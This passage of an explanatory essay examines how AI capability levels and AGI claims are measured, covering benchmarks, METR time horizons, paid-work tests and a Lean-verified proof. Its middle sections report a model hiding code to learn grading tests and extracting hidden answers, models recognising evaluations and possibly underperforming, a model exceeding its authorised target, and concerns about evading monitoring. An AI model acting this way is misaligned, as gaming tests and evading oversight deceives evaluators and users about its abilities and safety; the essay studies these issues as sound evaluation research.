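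ARC Prize does not call Astra AGI on either result. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and it said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove a system had this ability. The games are deterministic, have closed-ended rules and goals, and share much the same format. Doing well on them is evidence that a system can learn unfamiliar games of this kind, but they don't cover most of the skills people acquire.

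The result still matters because ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI. With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. The baseline comes from about 500 members of the public. For each level, it is the median number of actions among the players who completed it, so it excludes those who gave up.

OpenAI estimated from gameplay logs that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games. If the average were the same on the semi-private games, which ARC Prize used to test Astra, even Astra's lower score of 62.7% would beat it. The average may differ, though, since GPT-5.6 Sol scored considerably higher on the public games than on the semi-private ones.

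### Three treatments of cheating

METR's main measure of a model's software ability is its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test consists of more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day.

When METR (2026) ran the test on GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the tests METR would use to grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

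How testers count cheating can change a model's measured time horizon, which is the task length at which its success rate is 50%. Suppose a model tries a long task ten times, succeeds honestly three times, fails three times and cheats four times. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the testers discard the four cheating attempts, and 70% if cheating counts as success. The task could therefore lie beyond the model's horizon, exactly on it or within it.

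METR calculated GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon in all three ways.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The upper end of the second interval is more than five years of full-time work, because discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks. The third estimate is far outside the range in which METR considers its tasks reliable. According to Transformer, the first estimate puts GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, so how METR treats cheating also affects how the model ranks against its competitors.

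METR's standard method, which counts cheating as failure, suits a user who needs the work done, since a program that passes a test because the model found the answers may be useless for anything else. But it may be too harsh as a measure of ability, because the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly had it been unable to cheat. Counting cheating as success assumes that it would have solved all of them, and discarding the attempts assumes that they are similar to the rest, which is unlikely if the model cheats most when an honest solution is hard. Someone worried about cyberattacks could also reasonably regard finding a hole in the test environment as a relevant skill.

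METR does not consider any of the three numbers robust. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks, and that it would not enable fully automated AI research. It based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The conclusion is plausible, but it relies partly on OpenAI's own data, and OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post. METR understood the review to be about confidential information and did not change its conclusions as a result.

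METR believes the prompts in the harness and the exact wording of a task also affect how often a model cheats, so a stricter definition of cheating would not remove the problem. Another tester could use the same tasks and scoring rule but word the instructions differently and get a different horizon.

### Two tests of paid work

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index both compare a model's work with a professional's, so they are more relevant to levels such as Competent or Expert than a set of puzzle games is. But they give very different impressions of how close AI is to professional standards.

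OpenAI's researchers built the first of these tests, *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), which covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP. Its tasks come from the work of professionals with an average of 14 years of experience. Experts compare the model's output with a professional's and judge which is better, and the score is the share of comparisons that the model wins or ties. A score of 50% therefore means parity. In updated results, several models passed 50%, and the best won or tied roughly 74% of its comparisons.

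Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* contains 240 whole projects from freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace, in fields such as architecture, product design, animation and audio. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. Three evaluators compare the AI's files with the professional's and decide by majority whether a "reasonable client" would accept the AI's version as at least as good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

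When the index was launched, the best system automated 2.5% of projects. By July 2026 the best rate was 15.8%, for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, according to *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* by the Center for AI Safety, the non-profit that developed the index with Scale Labs. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports the newest result, 41.3%, for a model the company released in November 2026. The three other models scored in the same table range from 17.9% to 21.3%.

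Someone who looked only at GDPval might conclude that AI matches experienced professionals on most tasks, while someone who looked only at the Remote Labor Index might conclude that it still fails most projects. The pass mark explains little of this difference, because in both tests a model passes by doing at least as well as the professional. The age of the models explains little of it either. The 74% on GDPval came from an older model than the 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, and newer models would probably do better on GDPval, so the gap between equally recent models would probably be larger. OpenAI did not include GDPval in the tables it published with Astra.

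The kind of work probably explains more. A freelance project can require many files that must be consistent with one another, and one serious fault can make the whole delivery unacceptable. Scale Labs analysed the failures of early systems and found that 35.7% involved incomplete work, such as missing files or truncated videos, and 14.8% involved inconsistencies, such as a house whose design changed from one 3D view to the next. The most common problem was poor quality, in 45.6% of failures.

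Scores also depend on how the test is set up. Scale Labs originally allowed $30 of computation per project. For the July results, the Center for AI Safety raised this to $50, and to $150 for Fable 5. It also added a second AI agent that criticised the work until it approved the result or the budget ran out. The rise from 2.5% to 15.8% therefore reflects both better models and a set-up that got more out of them, and the published rates don't separate the two.

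The Remote Labor Index also casts doubt on using METR's time horizon as a general measure. A time horizon makes sense if tasks that take people longer are harder for AI, which METR's approach assumes for software. The Center for AI Safety found that success rates on freelance projects stayed flat or rose slightly as the projects took people longer. Current models fail at some tasks that professionals do quickly, such as transcribing music, but finish in minutes some digital art and code that would take a person hours. A model with an 11-hour horizon in software could therefore fail at a one-hour task in another trade.

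A model can score very differently on two tests of nearly the same skill. ExploitBench and ExploitGym both measure whether a model can turn known software vulnerabilities into working attacks. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 100% on the first and 42.4% on the second. A reader could conclude from the first score that Astra is at an expert level in this narrow skill, but might conclude otherwise from the second. Neither score shows what percentage of skilled people Astra outperforms, so neither is enough to establish its level.

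Even if GDPval and the Remote Labor Index agreed better, part of professional work would remain untested. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, argue that the tasks in both are well defined and relatively self-contained. They expect progress on the tests to accompany real usefulness, but they don't expect high scores to mean that AI can do a whole job. For example, the Remote Labor Index excludes work that involves direct contact with clients, yet many professionals spend much of their time finding out what a client wants. Brand and Burnham work at Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on the organisation's own tasks, and none met the standard for its employees.

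### Leaked, faulty and recognised tests

A test leaks when its questions or answers reach a model in training. ExploitBench is at risk of this because it uses vulnerabilities that people have already written about. OpenAI acknowledged this risk and built a second version using vulnerabilities from June to August 2026. Astra's score fell from 100% on the original to 39.0% on the new version, and GPT-5.6 Sol's fell from 78.5% to 5.5%.

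Either leakage or harder problems would produce a drop like this, and OpenAI, which built the new version itself, has not shown that the two sets are equally difficult. Memory also cannot explain all of Astra's success, since it discovered and used two previously unknown vulnerabilities during the test. But the new version does change the comparison between the models. GPT-5.6 Sol appeared nearly four fifths as capable as Astra on the original test and about a seventh as capable on the recent vulnerabilities.

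A developer can also inflate a score without any leak. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, point out that developers sometimes train AI systems specifically for the benchmark, and compare this with coaching a high school student specifically for the SAT, an American university entrance exam. The student gets better at the exam, but the score becomes a worse guide to the other abilities it was supposed to represent.

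Faulty grading can be just as damaging. The Center for AI Safety tried to replace the human evaluators of the Remote Labor Index with an AI judge, an agent that opened the files in real applications and decided whether a client would accept them. The researchers adjusted the judge until it agreed with people about four earlier models, which had a combined pass rate of 3.3%. When they used it on two newer models, it passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8% of Claude Opus 4.8's, while the human evaluators passed 6.25% and 8.33%.

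An AI judge can go wrong because it shares some of the weaknesses of the systems it grades. In one project, a client had asked for a floor plan, furniture layout options and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, along with a crude, malformed 3D model. To catch the model's flaws, a judge has to open it in the right software and inspect its geometry, and current AI agents are still weak at operating such software.

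The researchers caught the error only because people graded the same projects, which is expensive. The AI judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it could help track which model is better. But a ranking isn't enough to assign a capability level, which depends on whether a system has reached a fixed standard. The judge had looked accurate on the older models, and its error appeared when the models improved, which is when people most want to know whether a system has reached a new level.

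Finally, a model may recognise that it is being tested. In its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR observed "substantial situational awareness and reasoning about the evaluation environment". A model that can tell a test from ordinary use could behave better during the test than afterwards. It could also do worse on purpose, in which case a low score would not be good evidence of low ability. METR did not report that GPT-5.6 Sol held back in this way, so its observation is a reason for caution but doesn't show that any particular score was wrong.

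The concern is greater for tests of behaviour. OpenAI built a test of whether a model will go beyond its authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the safeguards used in OpenAI's products, and Astra never did. Astra may be much safer, but METR had warned in June, before Astra's release, that if future models showed far fewer bad tendencies, they might have learned to evade detection instead. Researchers can look for signs of this in a model's written reasoning, but OpenAI found Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's in tests that explicitly asked the models to evade monitoring.

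### A claim that software can check

Some claims about what AI has done do not stay in dispute. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had developed with Claude. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns the points at which a particular function equals zero. These points are closely related to how prime numbers are distributed.

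Alpöge wrote the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets software check each step of a mathematical argument. The proof has about 17 million lines in 175,187 files, far too many for a person to check. The communities behind Lean and Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics written in Lean, checked it in one day. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), they certified on 21 November that "both the statement and the proof" were correct.

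The verifiers had to check the statement as well as the proof, because Lean will accept a valid proof of the wrong statement. A correct proof of an easier claim labelled "the Riemann hypothesis" would still have left the hypothesis open. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that the verifiers used two independent tools to confirm that Alpöge's statement was identical to the definition already in Mathlib. They also confirmed that the proof relied only on Lean's three standard axioms, so he had not added the conclusion as an assumption.

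Several checkers written by different people then went through the proof, so a bug in one was unlikely to have let an error through. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran some of these checks. According to Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了*, one checker accepted the proof in about 28 minutes and another in just over three minutes.

Official recognition is much slower. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a solution. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* lists conditions that include publication in an eligible outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. The institute's website still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November. In December, IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported that the institute had not decided whether to award the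 prize to Alpöge, and quoted its president, Martin Bridson, as saying that the rules date from "a pre-AI era". The Oxford mathematician James Maynard noted that nobody fully understands the proof yet. None of this casts doubt on the result of the check, and mathematicians can accept that the hypothesis is true while they work to understand why and the institute decides on the prize.

A claim that a system is Competent AGI lacks a precise statement accepted in advance. The verifiers needed that first, and they had it, because mathematicians had accepted a statement of the hypothesis before anyone had a proof, and Mathlib contained its definition before Alpöge announced anything. Without a fixed set of tasks and a required share of them, two people who check the same results may be checking different claims.

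Even if everyone agreed on the tasks, the share and the reference population, a test would cover only a sample of tasks, so the next task could still reveal a serious weakness. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, by contrast, would cover every relevant zero of the zeta function, including those nobody will ever calculate.

The proof is also a fixed set of files that anyone can download and recheck, whereas a model's score can change with the harness, the reasoning effort or the wording of the task. Checking the proof takes no professional judgement, because Lean's rules determine whether each step is valid. There are no such rules for deciding whether a client would accept a bathroom design, and when the Center for AI Safety tried to automate that decision, its automated judge was wrong by a factor of two or three.

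Even a certified proof reveals little about the general level of the system that helped write it. Alpöge chose the direction of the research and says Claude far outpaced him near the end, but Lean checks only the argument and cannot show how much of it Claude could have found alone. The Riemann hypothesis, however difficult, is also only one task, and the rule requires a system to pass most of a broad set.

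Before a model is released, testers could publish the tasks, the harness, the graders, the pass mark and how they will treat cheating, and let independent groups repeat the test. That would make it much easier to agree on whether a system had passed. But people who think the tasks are too narrow, or the pass mark too low, could accept the result and still deny that the system is AGI.

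## What does broad use reveal that tests do not?

Broad use means many people using a system on tasks its developer did not choose. It partly addresses the objection that a test's tasks are too narrow, since users bring whatever work they have. But users rarely record what they tried and how often it worked, and without such records it is hard to assign a capability level based on their experience.

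### Looking for failures

Morris and colleagues point out that refuting a claim that a system has reached a level is much easier than confirming it. If a level required a system to pass every task, one ordinary failure would refute the claim, but no number of successes would prove it.

Successes still limit how often the system can be failing. Suppose it fails a share f of all tasks, and testers draw n tasks at random. The chance that they see no failures is (1 − f)ⁿ. With 95% confidence, they can rule out any f that makes this chance smaller than 5%, which leaves

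f < 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

After 300 tasks without a failure, testers can say that the system fails fewer than 1% of tasks, but they would need about 3,000 such tasks to say that it fails fewer than 0.1%.

However, the required share of tasks will probably be below 100%, so a system could fail some ordinary tasks and keep its level. Under a 90% rule, even 30 random tasks could be enough to settle whether a system qualifies. If it passed all 30, testers could conclude with 95% confidence that it fails fewer than 10% of tasks. If it failed seven or more, they could conclude that it fails more than 10%. One to six failures would leave the question open. A single embarrassing mistake therefore doesn't show that the system falls short of the level. The mistake is more serious if it is typical of a large family of tasks, such as remembering last week's conversations, or if passing that task is compulsory.

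A large population of users is much better than a laboratory at finding rare failures. If a system fails one task in 10,000, a 300-task test has a 97% chance of missing the problem, but users who try a million tasks will encounter it about 100 times. They will also try kinds of work that test designers leave out. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that tasks in real workplaces often depend on other tasks and on other people. Sometimes it isn't clear what needs doing, and colleagues may disagree about whether the finished work is any good. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, lists differences that METR acknowledges between real work and the tasks in its original time-horizon study. Software could score all of METR's tasks automatically, and none involved working with or against other agents. Few required careful use of a limited resource, and mistakes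 had serious consequences in very few.

The 3/n rule only covers tasks like those in the sample, though, and users don't pick their tasks at random. If a firm has 100 equally common kinds of task and a system can do 60 of them, employees will soon learn which 60 and stop giving it the rest. The system will then almost never fail in the firm's records, though it would fail on 40% of a random sample of the firm's work.

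Users can also count only the failures they notice. If they notice a share d of failures, n tasks with no noticed failures support an upper limit of about 3 ÷ (n × d) on the failure rate. For 300 tasks, the limit rises from 1% to 2% if users notice half of the failures, and to 5% if they notice one in five. OpenAI's researchers have to supervise AI agents closely because work that looks complete can contain mistakes that take a lot of correcting, according to TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*.

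Complaints can start before anyone has collected records. Google announced Gemini 4 on 30 September 2026. The next day, *Google stands by Gemini 4 performance as some claim it 'struggles'* (Schoon, 2026) reported claims that the model did badly in real use despite its impressive scores. Google disputed the claims. A list of failures can show that a model sometimes fails, but finding out how often requires counting the successes too.

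### Abilities that people found later

Use can also show that a system is more capable than its developer thought. OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, and in 2021 and 2022 researchers found that language models often did much better at arithmetic and logic if they wrote out intermediate steps before answering. *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima et al., 2022) reports that adding "Let's think step by step" to the questions raised the accuracy of a version of GPT-3 from 17.7% to 78.7% on one set of arithmetic word problems. An examiner who tested the model without that sentence would have badly underestimated its ability to solve these problems.

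Something similar happened in July 2026, when OpenAI let GPT-5.6 Sol keep its earlier reasoning and its score on ARC-AGI-3's public games nearly tripled. In both cases the model stayed the same and people found a better way to run it, which shows that a low score can reflect what testers have not yet thought of trying. But researchers made both discoveries, so they are not evidence that finding a hidden ability takes millions of users.

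Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* describes another case from 2026, as told by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. OpenAI had been giving its models unsolved mathematical problems for over a year when, after an upgrade, one of them began to answer long-standing questions one after another. OpenAI noticed because its staff had kept asking for something that earlier models could not do. A fixed test of problems that were difficult but manageable for earlier models would have shown only that the new model got more of them right.

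Pachocki says that new abilities appear as a model predicts text more accurately, but that it was not obvious in advance which abilities would appear at which level of accuracy. He expects more to appear as accuracy improves, but says that OpenAI doesn't know what they will be and may not be testing for them. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of accuracy.

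Testers can't write a test for an ability they haven't thought of, which is the best argument for waiting to see what people do with a system. This argument is weaker for general levels than for particular abilities, because a system moves up a general level only by improving on a large share of tasks. A trick that helps with one kind of puzzle will rarely be enough, though step-by-step reasoning was unusual in helping with many kinds of problem at once.

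### When real work goes worse than expected

METR published a trial in July 2025 in which 16 experienced open-source developers completed 246 tasks in software projects they knew well. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI tools. Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI. They had expected it to cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had made them about 20% faster.

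The trial is only indirect evidence about AI's level. It did not measure whether AI could do the tasks alone, and a tool that slows down an expert on a familiar project may still outperform a typical programmer who is new to the project. The trial is better evidence about how well people judge the AI tools they use. If experienced developers can be wrong about whether a tool saves them time, then favorable reports from a million users are weaker evidence than they seem, and dissatisfied users may also be mistaken.

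In February 2026, METR reported a follow-up in which developers from the original trial finished tasks about 18% faster with AI, and newly recruited developers about 4% faster. Both results were uncertain enough that a slowdown of up to 9% was still possible. Between 30% and 50% of developers also said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI, a problem the original trial had largely avoided. AI presumably helped a great deal on these tasks, so the measured speed-up was probably too low. As a tool becomes more useful, fewer people are willing to work without it, and researchers lose their comparison group.

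The September edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how often agents succeed at tasks the company's own researchers give them. An AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded and estimated how long it would have taken a person. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The analysis left out tasks with uncertain outcomes, which may have affected the success rates because those tasks are unlikely to be evenly split between success and failure.

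The November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents completed tasks on their own. From March to October, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Figures from OpenAI and TechRadar show that the rates varied a lot by type of work.

| Type of work | Success without human help |
|---|---|
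| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Writing code for running finished models | 25% |

Some of these are broad categories and others are specific tasks, so they may overlap. Even so, a single success rate could be misleading. A team that mainly used agents to watch training runs would think they were reliable, while a team that used them to write code for running models would see them fail three times out of four.

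Part of the improvement since March may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate, a caveat from OpenAI reported in Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). If researchers learned to avoid tasks that agents fail, success would rise even with no improvement in the models, but the figures would understate the improvement if better models encouraged researchers to delegate harder work. In September, OpenAI reported that researchers were increasingly delegating higher-level and longer tasks, which supports the second possibility. Sorting tasks by length only partly corrects for this shift.

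### Sixteen minutes or two hours

The technology writer Ramez Naam thinks these data discredit the best-known charts of AI progress. His *The Real World vs the Graphs* compares the lengths of tasks on which AI succeeds 80% of the time. For real work inside AI companies, he estimates about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The Google figure comes from a chart that the company released with Gemini 4 Argon. Naam raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools. Extrapolations from METR's tests give about six hours, 41 times the Google figure, and about nine hours, 33 times the OpenAI figure.

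OpenAI's two success rates for October make Naam's figure of 16 minutes for 80% success plausible. Agents succeeded on 46% of tasks of two to four hours and 35% of tasks twice as long, so the odds of success fell by a little over a third when the length doubled. If the odds change at the same rate for shorter tasks, agents would succeed on 80% of tasks that take about 15 minutes and 50% of tasks that take a little over two hours. The choice of success rate can therefore make the same agents look weak or strong. METR usually reports the length for 50% success, so comparing its headline figures with Naam's 16 minutes would exaggerate the gap. Naam avoids this by using 80% for both.

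Naam's comparison still has a problem, because a task's length depends on who does it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that its two-hour tasks would take two hours for someone with little context, such as a new employee or a freelancer. Someone who knew the project would be faster. Naam acknowledges this and cites an estimate that the difference could be as much as tenfold, but answers that his gaps are larger than that. The full tenfold correction would still reduce them from 33 and 41 times to about three and four times. OpenAI's September edition describes its task lengths only as the time a human would take, so it isn't clear how much of the correction to apply.

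Even a threefold gap would support Naam's main point, that agents do worse on the work people actually give them than the charts suggest. The commentator Richard Hanania found it persuasive, and in *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think* he cites Naam's chart against people who expect rapid progress because of measures such as METR's.

Agents can be useful even when their rate of unaided success is low. In an OpenAI survey, the median researcher would have given up 40% of their team's staff to keep the best coding agents for three months. In another, according to Infobae, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the company's newest internal model to the help of a mid-career engineer with a 2024 model. These are stated preferences from people who build the product, but they make sense if an agent's failures are quick to spot and its successes save hours.

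Agents that often fail alone could therefore still speed up research. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* discusses a METR study of Anthropic, which found that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the acceleration. Naam objects that Anthropic made METR remove the most compelling evidence from the published report. He also cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that higher spending and other inputs seem to explain much of the acceleration. But even if METR is right, its finding concerns people and agents working together, whereas Morris and colleagues' levels concern what a system can do by itself.

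### Does a level depend on what society does with a system?

In 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil, that a judgement that a system is AGI can "only meaningfully be made retrospectively". They argue that people care about AGI because they expect it to have enormous effects, but a definition has to refer to a system's properties, which are only loosely linked to its effects. The effects also depend on diffusion, the spread of a technology through firms and institutions, which requires people to build useful products, train workers, reorganise companies and write laws. This took decades for electricity, computing and the internet. So when a developer releases a system, its effects still depend on choices that people haven't made yet.

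Narayanan and Kapoor contrast AGI with the Manhattan Project. The explosion of the first bomb left no doubt that the project had reached its goal, and the weapon quickly affected the war and the world order. They expect AGI to have no obvious threshold and no immediate impact.

They also argue that nobody will know whether a system is even theoretically capable of automating real work until AI is in use throughout society, because nobody can imitate the world's complexity convincingly enough in a test. In their example, whether an AI could outperform a medical researcher depends partly on whether people let it run large experiments on patients, which they shouldn't and won't. On this view, it is a category error to test a system alone in a laboratory and ask whether it outperforms people at their jobs.

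The argument from effects works only if being AGI means having those effects. An AI system can have an ability before anyone knows what its consequences will be. Similarly, a trial can establish that a vaccine prevents a disease before anyone knows how many lives it will save, which depends on how many people take it.

Defining AGI by its effects also makes it hard to say which system is AGI. By Epoch AI's count, the leading model changed about every seven weeks from February 2024 to June 2026. At that rate, about 150 models would take the lead over twenty years of diffusion. The whole series would bring about the transformation, along with the firms and governments that adapted to it, so perhaps no single model would ever qualify as AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept this, since they don't think AGI is a milestone and say that definitions based on impact are not useful for practical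 purposes. But then their argument gives more reason to stop asking whether a particular model is AGI than to ask later.

Their claim about evidence holds up better, since internal use at OpenAI exposed failures that high benchmark scores would not suggest. But they overstate how long people would have to wait. OpenAI found these failures within months inside one company, and other researchers could sample real tasks from law firms, hospitals or schools without waiting for AI to spread through the economy. Sampling can't cover work that society forbids AI to do, such as experiments on patients. For that work, people could only test parts of the job or rely on simulations.

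Morris and colleagues judge a system by its potential instead of its deployment, so that its level does not depend on society. But potential can go undetected. The version of GPT-3 that Kojima and colleagues tested presumably had its potential for arithmetic before anyone asked it to reason step by step, so by this standard it was already better at arithmetic than anyone could have demonstrated. A developer could always claim that its system would reach the next level with a better prompt, and nobody could refute this by testing existing prompts.

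The principle is therefore usable only if testers fix the test conditions. Morris and colleagues also want tests to approximate how a system performs when people use it, rather than under ideal conditions. This is hard to reconcile with judging a system by its potential. They rated DALL-E 2 Expert in theory and perhaps only Competent in practice, so its level would depend on which principle took priority. Testers could report two levels, one for the best known way of running a system and another for typical use. The difference would also show how much people might gain by learning to use the system better.

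The tests needed to measure potential across a broad range of work don't exist yet, but some tests are becoming more like real work. In November 2026, METR updated its time-horizon study with much longer and more open-ended tasks. The update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also describes these capabilities in its title as "getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes one exercise in which models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers, who judged none of them useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kapoor welcomed the move towards more creative evaluations but said much more work was needed.

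These exercises exposed a weakness in judgement, which suggests that such failures can be found before AI spreads through the economy. But METR's staff had to decide what was useful, and another organisation might have applied a looser or stricter standard. Similar disagreements would have arisen if the models had designed evaluations for paying customers.

A system's potential is the better basis for its level, because potential doesn't change when a government bans the system or a rival product takes its customers. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a system's level, even if everyone agreed on it, would be a poor guide to its effects.

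### What ordinary use hides

Broad use can also make a system look weaker than it is. In November 2025, The Decoder's *OpenAI says your routine work is too mundane for you to notice* reported OpenAI's complaint that most people still saw AI as little more than chatbots or better search. OpenAI has an obvious interest in persuading people that its products are better than they think, but the complaint is plausible. Someone who uses a model for recipes and emails won't find out whether it can prove a theorem. If most requests are easy, models of very different ability will look much the same to most users.

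Price also limits what broad use reveals. In October 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 worth of agents a day at the company's list prices for outside developers, and the heaviest tenth used at least $23,000 worth. An outside customer would pay $48,000 for twenty days at the median rate. Most people will therefore never see what a model can do when someone runs many copies of it for hours. Because getting the best performance from a model may be expensive, customers can learn what it is capable of later than the developer's own staff do.

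Firms may also decline to give AI the work that would reveal its level. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* (Faster, Please!, May 2026) argued that a record result on METR's tests would not by itself persuade American companies to hand over control. Their caution may be sensible, given how often OpenAI's agents fail. But a firm that checks every step will not learn whether the agent could have finished the project alone. Low adoption is therefore weak evidence of low ability, because firms might behave the same way whether or not the agent was ready.

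Zvi quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who points out that AI companies have internal models more powerful than those they sell. Even a perfect survey of the public's experience would leave out these internal models.

Even when people use a system widely and keep good records, the results may arrive after other models have overtaken it. About seven months passed between the publication of METR's first developer trial and the report on its follow-up, long enough for the lead to change four or five times at the average rate. Simply counting failures could also take too long. A team that checked 60 tasks a day would need 50 days, or about seven weeks, to collect the 3,000 failure-free tasks that support a claim of a failure rate below 0.1%. By then, another model would typically be in the lead.

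Evidence of success stays relevant for longer than evidence of failure. If a model has kept a firm's accounts reliably for a year, its successors probably can too, although an update sometimes makes a model worse at particular tasks. A model's failure at this task is much weaker evidence about its successors, which may not have the same problem. Critics may therefore need only a few days to show that a model has not reached a level, but they will have to repeat the work for the next model.

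## Why do experts disagree about the level of current systems?

In September 2026, experts who had seen the same published results for GPT-6 Astra disagreed about whether it was AGI. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, posted on 6 September that "AGI has arrived". According to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, Gary Marcus answered hours later that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions".

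Huang had given a modest definition of AGI earlier in the year. R&D World reports that he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AGI already existed, giving the example of an AI agent that creates a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero. One lucky app would satisfy this definition, so people who use AGI to mean broad competence could agree with Huang about the app and still reject his claim that AGI exists.

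### The case that AGI is already here

Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks of the University of California San Diego, whose fields include philosophy, linguistics and computer science, made a more careful case in their *Nature* article of February 2026. According to Erika Johnson's article for the university, they define general intelligence by breadth and depth. Breadth means abilities in several domains, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth means strong performance within them. They don't require perfection, mastery of every task or superhuman ability, because individual people have general intelligence without any of these.

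Chen and colleagues assess systems against tiers of increasingly demanding evidence instead of a single test. The lowest tier requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert tier requires gold-medal results in academic olympiads, doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific discoveries, which few people ever make. They argue that the best language models had passed the first two tiers months before Astra's release. Other researchers at the university found in March 2025 that judges in a Turing test took GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, more often than they did the actual people.

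Comparing models with individual people is a good answer to anyone who demands perfection. People have false memories, so a model that invents facts need not be disqualified. Nor need a model that lacks a body, since Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech and nobody thought him less intelligent for it. The same reasoning could excuse a model's poor long-term memory, because a person with severe amnesia can still be intelligent. But that person would need a lot of support to do most jobs, so the comparison is better evidence of general intelligence in Chen and colleagues' sense than of AGI defined by work.

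Some critics object to judging people and models only by their outputs. The concept of intelligence comes from people, and engineers built language models to predict text, so similar answers may not be evidence of the same ability. This worry is serious when a model might be repeating its training data, but less so when it solves a problem nobody had solved before. Knowing that a model predicts text also doesn't explain how it does so well, and Bergen himself says "we do not understand why we were successful".

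In *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point*, Rodriguez Louro and Rodger (2026) object to comparing AI with individuals because, they argue, human intelligence is social, embodied and collective. If they are right, a single person would also fall short of human intelligence, and no percentile of individuals could measure it.

Agüera y Arcas, who declared with Norvig in 2023 that AGI was already here, still thinks so. Musser quotes him in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* as saying that "we got AGI when we started to have language". He argues that predicting the next word requires so much knowledge of the world that a model trained to do it can attempt an open-ended range of tasks. He treats its skill at those tasks as a separate matter. The first large language models were general but barely articulate, while a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow. On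 this definition, Astra's predecessors were already AGI, and Astra is only a better one.

Forrester, a consultancy, accepts that AGI has arrived but considers it barely competent. It accuses critics of moving the standard towards superintelligence, and singles out Marcus, who helped write the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues but then turned the debate to ten requirements from a bet. Forrester regards several of these requirements as closer to superintelligence than to AGI. Its complaint would be stronger if Astra had met the earlier definition. GPT-5 fell well short of that definition in 2025, scoring 57%.

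### The case that it is not

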